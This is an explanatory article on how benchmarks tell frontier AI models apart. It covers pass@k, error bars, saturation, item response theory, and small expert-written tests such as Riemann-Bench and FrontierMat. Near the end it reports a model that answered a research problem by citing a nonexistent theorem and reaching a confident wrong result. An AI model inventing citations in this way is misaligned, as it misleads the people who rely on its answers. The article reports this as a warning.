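# Depth or Breadth in Testing Frontier AI Models: Small Curated Benchmarks and the Power to Tell Strong Models Apart

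## What a benchmark score measures and what happens near the top

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress from year to year. Governments and safety teams also use them when deciding which models need stronger safeguards. The best-known recent benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

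A benchmark becomes much less useful once the best models all score near the top, and benchmark designers disagree about what should come next. Some write a few very difficult problems and have experts check each one. Others want more problems or a wider range of subjects, and still others use statistics to pick a small test out of a large one. Comparing these approaches requires knowing what a score measures and how much of it is due to chance.

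A problem is one scored unit of a benchmark, such as a question, a programming exercise, or a task for an agent that works in a computer terminal. A grader is the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose grader only has to compare one letter with another. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of competition problems. Its grader compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises. Its grader runs the model's program against an average of 7.7 tests per exercise. All three graders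 check only the final output, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

Accuracy is the share of problems a model gets right. A model that solves 90 problems out of 100 has an accuracy of 90%.

### More than one attempt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. A score from one attempt at each problem doesn't show how much the chance of success varies between problems. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems that their model, Codex, solved on a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

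Two measures deal with it, and *N-GRPO* (2026) sets out the definitions side by side. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts at each problem, and it estimates what one attempt is worth. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) counts the ways of choosing b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Evaluators then average the result over the problems.

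A model's score with one attempt per exercise can be far below its score with many. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per exercise and 70.2% with a hundred. Even an exercise with a success rate of 0.005 has about a 39% chance of being solved at least once in a hundred independent attempts. The higher score matters in practice only when there is a way to pick out a correct attempt, such as a programmer's set of tests, so it isn't relevant to someone who asks a chatbot one question.

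A large k also makes it harder to tell models apart, because it gives them more chances to reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, as *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) measured how many attempts per problem it took for the ranking of eleven models to settle, using small sets of contest mathematics problems. On problems from HMMT, a student tournament, the ranking by average accuracy settled after about 44 attempts and the ranking by pass@k after about 70. On two years of the AIME, an American school competition, the pass@k ranking often never settled. The comparison somewhat favours the average, because the reference ranking was itself based on the average over 80 attempts. Still, mean@k is the better guide to which model is more likely to be right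 the first time.

### The error in a single score

Even a model that never changed its answers would get a different score on a different set of problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random draw from a very large pool that nobody has seen. The score then estimates how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error gives the typical size of the miss. For problems marked simply right or wrong it is

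SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

with p the accuracy and n the number of problems. Take a model that scores 90% on 100 problems. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 84% to 96%. On 25 problems the same 90% would carry an error of 6 points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many problems.

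Running a model several times on each problem averages out the model's own randomness, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which problems the designer happened to include. Miller works through a case in which problem difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Two attempts per problem cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. A hundred runs on 25 problems therefore measure the model's performance on those 25 precisely but leave its performance on another 25 uncertain.

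A few specialists write the hard problems one at a time, rather than drawing them at random from a pool. The error from the choice of problems still matters for most uses of a score, because almost everyone treats a mathematics score as evidence about mathematics in general. A reader who cares only about those particular problems can ignore it.

The formula is also unreliable on small sets. If a model solves 25 problems out of 25, the formula gives an error of zero, which is clearly wrong. Hariri and colleagues instead recommend a Bayesian estimate, which starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely and updates on the results. With this method, a single perfect run on 25 problems yields an estimate of about 96%, with some uncertainty around it.

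### From thousands of problems to a few dozen

MMLU is a large test of 15,908 questions, which students collected from free sources online. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and 14,079 of them were set aside for scoring. In 2020, the largest version of GPT-3 got 43.9% right, while its smaller versions scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports later scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

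*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 math word problems for schoolchildren. About 1,000 are for testing and the rest are for training. A typical problem asks how many of 36 sodas are left after six guests have each drunk some. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Extrapolating from their results, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach 80% by ordinary fine-tuning.

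MATH was harder. It has 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, and models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% at launch. Hendrycks and colleagues also extrapolated, estimating that a model would need 10^35 parameters to score 40%, which they called impractical. They expected progress to depend more on new methods than on bigger models, and it did come largely from new methods, such as training models to reason at length before they answer.

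*RIEMANN-BENCH* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now exceed 90% on MATH. It also cites a 2025 result in which OpenAI's o4-mini, using a Python interpreter, scored 99.5% on that year's AIME. AIME problems belong to the hardest level of MATH, so grade-school problems can hardly separate such models any more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists MMLU among the tests on which the best systems meet or exceed the human baseline.

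Some developers have stopped reporting scores on these tests. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, came without scores for MMLU or MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes the omission but cautions that a developer may leave out a score because of cost or positioning. The scores above 90% are therefore better evidence than the missing scores that a test is no longer useful.

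Many newer tests are much smaller. One year's AIME has about 30 problems, and Riemann-Bench, the research-level set from Garre and colleagues, has 25. HumanEval was already small in 2021, but a few dozen problems would once have seemed enough only for a pilot study.

### Ceiling, headroom, saturation, stagnation, contamination

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a model can reach. It is 100% unless some of the problems are faulty. If 4 out of 100 reference answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score 96%. Human scores are a poor estimate of the ceiling. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 out of 20 on a sample from MATH and missed the other two because of arithmetic slips.

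Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the ceiling. With o1 at 91.8%, MMLU had at most about 8 points of headroom left.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer reliably tell them apart. If five models score between 97% and 99% on a test of 100 problems, each score has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so their order could easily change with another 100 problems.

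Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this pattern in 60 language-model benchmarks. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical error of that gap, and found high or very high saturation in 29. That count depends heavily on how they calculated the error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they replaced n, the number of test questions, with its square root in the standard formula, which enlarges every error and so raises the count. Using n itself leaves the order of the benchmarks much the same but moves most of them into a different saturation band. They also treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be tests on which the leading models have similarly low scores.

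That last condition, in which the top models are indistinguishable although plenty of headroom remains, is called stagnation. Riemann-Bench looked like this in early 2026, when seven frontier models scored between 2% and 6%, a spread equal to the credit for a single problem. Stagnation can end abruptly when better models arrive. The best models at first solved under 2% of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-written mathematics problems. Garre and colleagues cite a later Google system that scored 48% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part.

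A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or answers were in a model's training data, so the model can score well by recalling them rather than by skill. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand for this reason. Codex had trained on public code from GitHub, where more than ten repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. MMLU was at risk of contamination from the start because its questions came from the open web.

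Saturation is not a problem if the models have mastered the task, but models with equal scores near the ceiling can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found such differences in an experiment that used only problems the models had answered correctly. A judge model compared the written solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how the models would do on harder problems. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. The method is not yet dependable. Across earlier periods in mathematics and science, it failed to beat the saturated scores in four cases out of ten.

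### Two meanings of breadth and two of depth

People often describe the old tests as broad and the new ones as deep. Each word has two meanings, and much of the disagreement over benchmark design comes from switching between them.

Breadth can mean the number of problems, which governs the standard error, or the range of subjects, which governs what the score measures. GSM8K has many problems but only one subject. A test with one question from each of MMLU's 57 subjects would cover a wide range, but a score of 90% on it would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. Subject labels don't guarantee range either. *BenchScope* (2026) uses the results of thousands of models to estimate how many independent abilities a benchmark measures, and its estimate for MATH, which has seven subject labels, is 1.3.

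Depth may mean how difficult each problem is and how long a chain of reasoning it takes, or how much expert checking it received. GPQA, a set of 448 science questions that Wolfe contrasts with MMLU in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, was checked extensively. After the author wrote each question, two other experts worked through it, and then three skilled people from outside the field tried it with unrestricted use of the web. A computer program, by contrast, can generate thousands of tasks that look difficult without any expert reading them.

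A task's difficulty can come from the amount of work it requires or from its depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) separated the two for terminal tasks in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* They told agents how many turns they had and looked for the smallest limit under which each task could still be solved. Of the machine-generated tasks that the agents could solve at all, 94% needed three turns or fewer, so these long tasks were not deep in this sense. *DepthCharge* (2026) instead uses "depth" to mean the number of successive follow-up questions a model gets through within one field.

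A small test can have hard problems and still give noisy scores, so someone who praises its difficulty and someone who objects to the noise may both be right. Only some of a test's qualities trade off against one another. More checking means fewer problems, because an expert who spends a day checking one problem cannot spend that day writing another. Difficulty and range of subjects don't trade off in this way, since a test of 25 problems can be very hard whether it covers one field or 25.

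## What it means for a test to tell strong models apart

A test tells two models apart when the gap between their scores is larger than chance would usually produce. This discriminative power depends on the models as well as the test, so the same problems can clearly separate weak models but barely separate strong ones.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, compare three models on two tests. On MATH-500, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On a proof-writing task from their own benchmark, ProofGrid, the same models scored 35%, 94% and 49%. Some of the wider spread comes from the change of skill, since writing a formal proof is different from finding a numerical answer. Even so, DeepSeek's half-point lead over Gemini on MATH-500 could not have predicted Gemini's 45-point lead on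 the proof task.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also distinguish two kinds of saturation. In ceiling saturation, the strongest two or three models score around 95% or higher. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%. They think only discriminative saturation makes a test obsolete, because a school exam is still useful when a few students get everything right. That is true for ranking the whole field, but ceiling saturation makes a test useless for choosing between the two best models.

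The same caution applies to claims about which subjects separate models well. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how sharply the questions in each MMLU subject separate a group of models. High-school government and politics ranked near the top, and abstract algebra and college mathematics near the bottom. But the algebra questions were relatively hard for these models, and they might separate a stronger group better than any other part of the test.

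### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational and psychological testing, turns this dependence into a formula. It gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, and it puts both on the same scale. In the one-parameter version, the chance that the model solves the problem is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 95% if it is three units above.

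The two-parameter version adds a discrimination value a for each problem:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the problem's difficulty. A model half a unit above the difficulty has a 52.5% chance of success when a = 0.2, 62.2% when a = 1, and 81.8% when a = 3. When a is close to zero, every model has close to a 50% chance.

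The unit of the scale is a convention. Arkoudas and Batzoglou set it by assuming that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a difference of 0.5 is half a standard deviation among models like those in their study. The unit would change with a different group of models.

To fit such a model, a researcher starts with a table of right and wrong answers from a group of calibration models and looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain it. The group is often small. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used 102 models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had 24, so they estimated each problem's difficulty and discrimination from 24 right-or-wrong results. They used prior assumptions to limit extreme values, but they warn that the discrimination estimates are still fragile.

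The theory also assumes that one main ability drives the results and that, once this ability is known, success on one problem doesn't help predict success on another. Benchmarks often violate the second assumption. Some ProofGrid problems belong to families that share a hidden structure, and a model that knows the trick tends to solve the whole family. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore fitted those families separately. Ten problems that depend on one trick carry less information than ten unrelated problems, regardless of the value the formula gives.

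### How much one problem can tell

Fisher information measures how much the result on one problem tells about a model's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P).

For a given a, the product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, so the information peaks at a²/4 when the model solves the problem half the time. It drops to about a fifth of the peak at a 95% success rate and to about a twenty-fifth at 99%. At 99%, the model will almost always solve the problem, but so will a somewhat better model, so a correct answer gives little help in deciding which of the two is taking the test.

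The information from separate problems adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five problems with a = 1, all at the ideal difficulty, give a total of 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 and a standard error of 0.4. A hundred such problems reduce it to 0.2.

The information depends on θ because P does. One ProofGrid problem has a difficulty of 1.19 and a discrimination of 1.53. The problem's information is 0.58 for a model with an ability of 1.2, about the level of Gemini 3, and 0.07 for a model at −1.0, about the level of Grok-3. Hofmann and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulated training run on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The most informative problems were very easy at the start of the run and very difficult at the end. Adaptive tests therefore give different models different problems.

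### Problems that everyone solves, or nobody

A problem that every model solves adds one point to every score, and a problem that no model solves adds none, so neither changes the gaps between scores or helps rank the models. An unsolved problem may still become useful for ranking later, if a better model solves it.

If k out of 12 models solve a problem, it separates k(12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs of models. A problem that six models solve separates 36 pairs, and one that eleven solve separates 11. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted these separations for 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All 12 models solved 143 of the questions and none solved 5, so 148 questions (36.5%) separated no pair. One set of 134 questions, a third of the test, supplied 68.9% of the separations. The usual error formula with n = 406 is still right for a single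 model's score, but a gap of a few points between two models depends on far fewer than 406 questions.

Information can be spread even more unevenly across the problems in safety tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calculated how much information each problem gives about a model of median ability. In AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, a few sharp problems supplied most of the information, and the great majority supplied very little. The information was spread more evenly in SimpleSafety.

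The shortage of informative problems is worse for frontier models than for the median model. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) counted the problems with almost no information at five levels of ability and found the most for the weakest and strongest models. It also compared two ways of calculating the information, one that treats the fitted values as exact and one that averages over their uncertainty. The two rankings of problems had a correlation of +0.28 at the 25th percentile of ability and −0.40 at the 75th, so for fairly strong models the two methods tended to favour opposite problems. Using fitted values to pick the best problems for frontier models means relying on the least certain part of the fit.

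*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds contamination to the formal account. Its formula for a problem's power to tell models apart starts with a term that depends on the distance between the problem's difficulty and the ability of current frontier models. The paper then multiplies that term by 1 − z, where z measures how predictable the problem has become through leaks or targeted training. Even a problem at the ideal difficulty loses its power once developers have trained on something very similar.

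### A worked example: 820 problems or 124

Suppose that two models differ by 0.5 on the ability scale and that every problem has a = 1. How many problems does a test need before the expected gap between their scores reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance? With p₁ and p₂ as the two success rates, the number is

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

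The same difference in ability takes more problems to detect when the problems are easy. On problems that the weaker model solves 95% of the time, the stronger one solves 96.9%, and the formula gives about 820 problems to detect that 1.9-point gap. On problems that the weaker model solves half the time, the stronger one solves 62%, and about 124 problems are enough.

| Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves | Gap in points | Problems needed |
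|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | about 820 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | about 124 |
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 | about 520 |

One problem of the right difficulty therefore helps tell two strong models apart as much as six or seven easy ones. This is the best statistical argument for a difficult test, and it explains how a benchmark with a hundred or so problems can separate models that tie on a benchmark with several hundred. But much of the advantage is gone when the weaker model solves only one problem in twenty, as the last row of the table shows.

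But even at the ideal difficulty, 25 problems are too few to separate the two models reliably. The expected gap is still 12 points, but its standard error is 14. If each model took the test once, the weaker one would score higher about 15% of the time and tie about 8% of the time. For the expected gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the stronger model would have to solve about 76% of the problems while the other solved 50%. That requires an ability lead of about 1.15, more than twice the lead in the example.

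A small test could be enough if its problems discriminated more sharply between models. Doubling a from 1 to 2 cuts the number of problems needed from 124 to about 32, because information grows with the square of a. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report a problem with a discrimination of about 2.45, but finding enough such problems is difficult. A designer can't measure a problem's discrimination until a good number of models have attempted it, and by then it may be too easy for the next generation.

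### Why the minimum is not enough

The numbers in the table are minimums, and a careful designer would want about twice as many. If the expected gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will fall short of that threshold by chance about half the time, and the test will miss a real difference.

Kotawala (2026) calculates in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that finding the difference 80% of the time requires an expected gap of about 2.80 standard errors. The number of problems needed grows with the square of that figure, so it roughly doubles, to about 1,670 easy problems or 250 well-placed ones. In a real case from the paper, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 problems of HellaSwag. One standard test gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold for significance, but the benchmark had only about half the problems needed to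 detect a gap of that size reliably.

If both models take the same test, comparing them problem by problem reduces the number of problems needed. Some problems are hard for both models and others are easy for both, and this shared variation cancels out in the differences between their results. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired comparison typically needed less than half as many problems as one that treated the two scores as unrelated. Pairing helps on real benchmarks because their problems vary in difficulty, but it doesn't help in the worked example, where all the problems are equally difficult. Even with pairing, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), which has 12,032 problems, fell short of the 80% standard for four of the nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten.

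### What one point can hide near the top

A small gap between high scores can mean a large difference in reliability. A model that improves from 98% to 99% halves its errors, while one that improves from 50% to 51% reduces them by a fiftieth. On the ability scale with a = 1, the first improvement is a gain of 0.70 and the second a gain of 0.04.

The difference matters most when a task has many steps and a single failure spoils the result. A model with a 98% chance of success at each of 100 independent steps finishes about 13% of such tasks, while a model with a 99% chance finishes about 37%. A buyer who ignores this one-point difference could overlook a model that completes nearly three times as many of these tasks.

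Detecting a small gap also takes many prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives an unsafe answer to 1% of prompts and a better one that halves this rate. An evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts for each model to detect the improvement 80% of the time. None of the eight safety test suites in the study is that large. Their chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100.

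Near a test's ceiling, readers can wrongly dismiss a one-point lead because it looks small, or wrongly take it as proof that the leader is better. The second mistake is more likely on a test of a few hundred problems, where one point is a handful of answers. Faulty problems make scores harder to interpret because they put the real ceiling somewhere below 100%.

### A harder test in practice: FrontierMat

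*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a case in which a hard test showed a difference that an easier one had missed. FrontierMat has 330 multiple-choice problems from current materials research, each about what a real study found or what follows from its evidence. The team tested the official release of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, and a copy they had trained further on materials science. On MaScQA, an older set of 650 questions from a graduate entrance examination, the release scored 94.8% and the copy 94.9%. On FrontierMat, they scored 36.7% and 55.4%, a gap of 18.7 points.

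The comparison somewhat favours FrontierMat, because the team designed the extra training around weaknesses that the benchmark had exposed, although they kept its problems out of the training data. The scoring rule may also have helped the trained copy. An answer that includes any wrong option gets zero. On problems with several correct options, four of the five general-purpose models ticked every correct option and at least one wrong one 35% to 49% of the time, compared with 5% for the trained copy. Some of its lead may therefore come from learning not to tick extra options. But the copy also gained 8.6 points on MSQA and 14.0 on MatSciBench, two public tests in the same field, so the improvement was real even though MaScQA didn't show it.

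The ceiling explains only part of this. If the problems within each test were equally difficult, with a = 1, the two FrontierMat scores would imply an ability gap of about 0.76, enough to raise a MaScQA score from 94.8% to about 97.5%. A gap of nearly 3 points would probably show up on 650 questions. The calculation is rough because real tests mix difficulties, but it suggests that the extra training didn't help with most of the last 5% of MaScQA questions. Those questions may require unrelated knowledge or be faulty.

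FrontierMat tells some of the leading models apart, but not all of them. GPT-6-Astra scored 53.7%, GPT-6-Sol 51.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 47.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 47.3% and GLM-5.3 45.0%. To see how much the ranking depended on the choice of problems, Chen, Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of 330 from the original problems, allowing repeats, and ranked the models on each set. GPT-6-Astra came first in 97% of the draws, and the two GPT-6 models took the top two places in 94%.

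Those percentages are less decisive than they may seem, because the usual significance test allows for an error in either direction and so requires a lead in about 97.5% of such draws. The team's own paired test found no significant difference between GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6-Sol, or between GPT-6-Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it did find that GPT-6-Astra was significantly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. With 330 hard problems, a lead of 6 points was significant, but one of 2 points was not.

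The team also checked whether individual problems favour the stronger models. For each problem, they correlated the models' scores on it with their scores on all the others. A positive correlation means that models that do well on the other problems also tend to do well on that one. Where the correlation could be calculated, it was positive for 73% of problems, with a median of 0.36. If the problems had nothing in common, only about half the correlations would be positive, so the set as a whole measures something shared. The correlation for any single problem means little because it comes from just six models. For 153 of the 330 problems, nearly half the benchmark, it could not be calculated because all six models received the same score, so those problems did not help to rank the models.

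All five general-purpose models solved 105 of the problems, and none fully solved another 129 (39%). Chen, Huang and colleagues count the unsolved problems as headroom, which is reasonable if the reference answers are right. But on 81 of them, at least three models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Models with similar training might well share a misconception, but a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Until someone rechecks these problems, we know that scores could rise but not by how much.

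### Measuring discrimination from published scores

Problem-by-problem results are often unavailable, so some researchers try to judge benchmarks from their published scores alone. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 158 benchmarks, using the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The index gives roughly equal weight to how well a benchmark separates models, how much room it leaves for higher scores, and its use in evaluating capable models. Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, ranked first.

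The discrimination part combines two measures. The first is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than a small threshold, which Zhu and colleagues set at 2% of the distance between the highest and lowest scores. It shows whether models are bunched together. The second is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores, which shows how widely the models are spread. A benchmark can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if 20 models were spaced evenly between 80% and 90%, nearly every pair would count as different, although all the scores would fall within 10 points.

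Neither measure accounts for the number of problems, so neither can distinguish a real spread from a random one. Suppose a large group of equally able models each took a 25-problem test once, with a 50% chance of solving each problem. Luck alone would put about 26 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles. On a 2,500-problem test, the gap would be less than 3 points. By this measure the small test would look ten times better, even though the models are equally able. For comparison, the actual spread on MMLU-Pro is 14 points across 47 models. Developers often average several runs on small tests, which removes some of the luck, but the index makes no adjustment for luck whether or not they do.

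The 2% threshold depends on the range of the scores and not on their standard error, so it is not a reliable guard against noise. HumanEval gets a perfect result on the pair measure because all six pairs among its four models differ by more than the threshold. But the threshold is smaller than the value of one of HumanEval's 164 problems, and a score of 90% on the test has a standard error of more than 2 points. HumanEval still gets a higher discrimination score than MMLU-Pro, which has over 70 times as many problems. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, has a nearly perfect discrimination score and ranks second in the whole index, based on only three models.

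Zhu and colleagues found that moving the threshold anywhere between 0.5% and 5%, or using different percentiles, barely changed the overall ranking of benchmarks. This shows that the index is stable, but not that the gaps are real, because every threshold they tried was a fraction of the same observed range.

A test can produce a real spread in scores without separating the strongest models. Tau2-bench-Telecom, a test of customer-service agents, has one of the highest discrimination scores in the index, with 64 points between the 10th and the 90th percentile of 25 models. But its headroom score is very low, because the average result, weighted towards the more capable models, is already about 89%. The test separates models that can handle the procedure from models that can't, and most of the strong ones can. For the leading models, the useful figure is the gap between their scores divided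 by the standard error of that gap, which is the basis of Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index.

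## The case for a few difficult, carefully checked problems

Designers who prefer small, hard tests give several independent reasons. Very difficult problems leave room for scores to rise as models improve. Few people can write such difficult problems, and experts can thoroughly check a few dozen but not thousands. A small set is easier to keep out of training data, and it costs less to run when an AI agent spends hours on each attempt. A single hard problem can also be worth studying in detail, which is rarely true of one question among thousands.

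Surge AI makes the headroom claim most directly, arguing in an article about its own benchmarks that the tests which still separate frontier models come from people with deep expertise. Surge sells expert-made evaluation data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and a test that every model fails helps it advertise. The argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to check how low the scores really were.

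### Riemann-Bench at launch

Surge, which helped create the GSM8K set of school word problems, released a much harder mathematics test, Riemann-Bench, in April 2026. Garre and colleagues collected its 25 problems from mathematics professors, graduate students and former olympiad medallists with doctorates. The problems came from the contributors' own research and had often taken them weeks to solve. Each has a single exact answer that a program can check, and there is no partial credit. One problem is to count the multibasic modules, a kind of algebraic structure, that satisfy three conditions. An expert estimated that it would take a specialist 40 to 50 hours.

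Two other experts then solved each problem without seeing the author's solution. They also looked for ambiguous wording and judged whether the problem was hard enough. Surge revised or dropped the problems that failed.

Every model made 100 attempts at each problem, with a Python interpreter and web search. Scores are pass@1, the average share of attempts that succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6%, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored 4%, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 3%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2%. The same models, or closely related ones, had almost perfect scores on the AIME. Garre and colleagues wrote that their set-up made the gaps reflect "genuine mathematical reasoning limitations rather than implementation bottlenecks".

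### The labour of writing and checking

Solving a problem from scratch is a much stronger check than reading the author's solution, because a reader can follow a wrong step without noticing it. It also takes a lot of time. If every problem took as long as the one about modules, the two checkers would spend 80 to 100 hours on each and at least 2,000 hours on the whole set. The same checks on 500 problems would take more than twenty working years. Even this method can miss a fault, since two solvers may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Audits have found errors in other tests that experts wrote.

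When the answers are proofs, experts have to check the models' work as well. In February 2026, the research mathematicians who run the First Proof project released ten questions from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They had solved each one in about five pages or less but had not published the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal round in June, for which thirty specialists met for two days to referee 39 solutions from four AI systems, with at least two referees on each solution. Four systems working on 500 problems would produce 2,000 solutions, which would take about fifty such meetings to referee. Abouzaid said that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions are to check (Moskowitz, *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*).

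Suitable problems are also scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might pose and solve only a few such questions a year. In February they said that ten questions were too few to count as a benchmark. In June, after improving the controls and the grading, they called the new set a benchmark, although it also had ten questions.

The scarcity applies to research problems with unpublished solutions, not to hard questions in general. Humanity's Last Exam collected 2,500 expert-level questions from many contributors, and frontier models scored below 10% on it at launch. It could collect that many because it did not ask for problems that take weeks or two independent solutions to each.

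### What privacy protects

Surge keeps Riemann-Bench private and tests developers' models through a controlled service, so it can reuse the problems as new models appear. However, Surge has published the module problem as an example from the benchmark, and the leaderboard page by Garre and colleagues showed three sample problems in full. If all three are among the benchmark's 25 problems, 12% of the test is public, and the models can search the web while they work.

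Sending a problem to a commercial model also puts it on the developer's servers. When Abouzaid and colleagues tried out their questions before the February round, Google kept the queries for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the June round, they switched to connections that retained no data, so they could not try the problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in advance. Developers may still have access to problems that are kept from the public. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions.

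Fewer people handle a small set of problems, but each leaked problem distorts the score more. One leak can add 4 percentage points to a score on a 25-problem test, compared with 0.2 on a 500-problem test.

First Proof publishes everything after each round, including the problems, the solutions and the referees' reports. Anyone can look for mistakes, but the organisers then need ten new problems for the next round. Outsiders can't check Surge's answers this way, so they have to trust a company that profits from the test's reputation.

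### The cost of long runs

Hard problems often lead to long, expensive attempts. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks for AI agents, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting averaged 1.73 hours and $26.91 per run, and one run in twenty took more than 5.28 hours. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) allows each model up to $300 for each of 68 unsolved problems, so a single attempt at the whole set can cost $20,400. At these prices, most evaluators could not afford a test with thousands of problems.

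But this argument fits Riemann-Bench badly, because the labour of writing and checking problems keeps it small. Each model made 100 attempts at each of 25 problems, and the same 2,500 runs could have covered 2,500 problems once each. At the average *FrontierPhysics* price, those runs would cost about $67,000. Repeated attempts don't reduce the error from the choice of problems, so an evaluator with a fixed computing budget would usually do better with more problems and fewer attempts at each.

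### One problem as a case study

A score of zero doesn't show how a model failed. Garre and colleagues describe one failed attempt at the module problem, in which the model ignored the definitions in the question and used an unrelated theory of "generalized scales". It then cited a theorem from a reference that does not exist and arrived at 2^299, which was wrong by orders of magnitude. The answer reads like competent mathematics, so the example is a useful warning to anyone who relies on such a model. Garre and colleagues say this pattern recurs, but they don't report how often.

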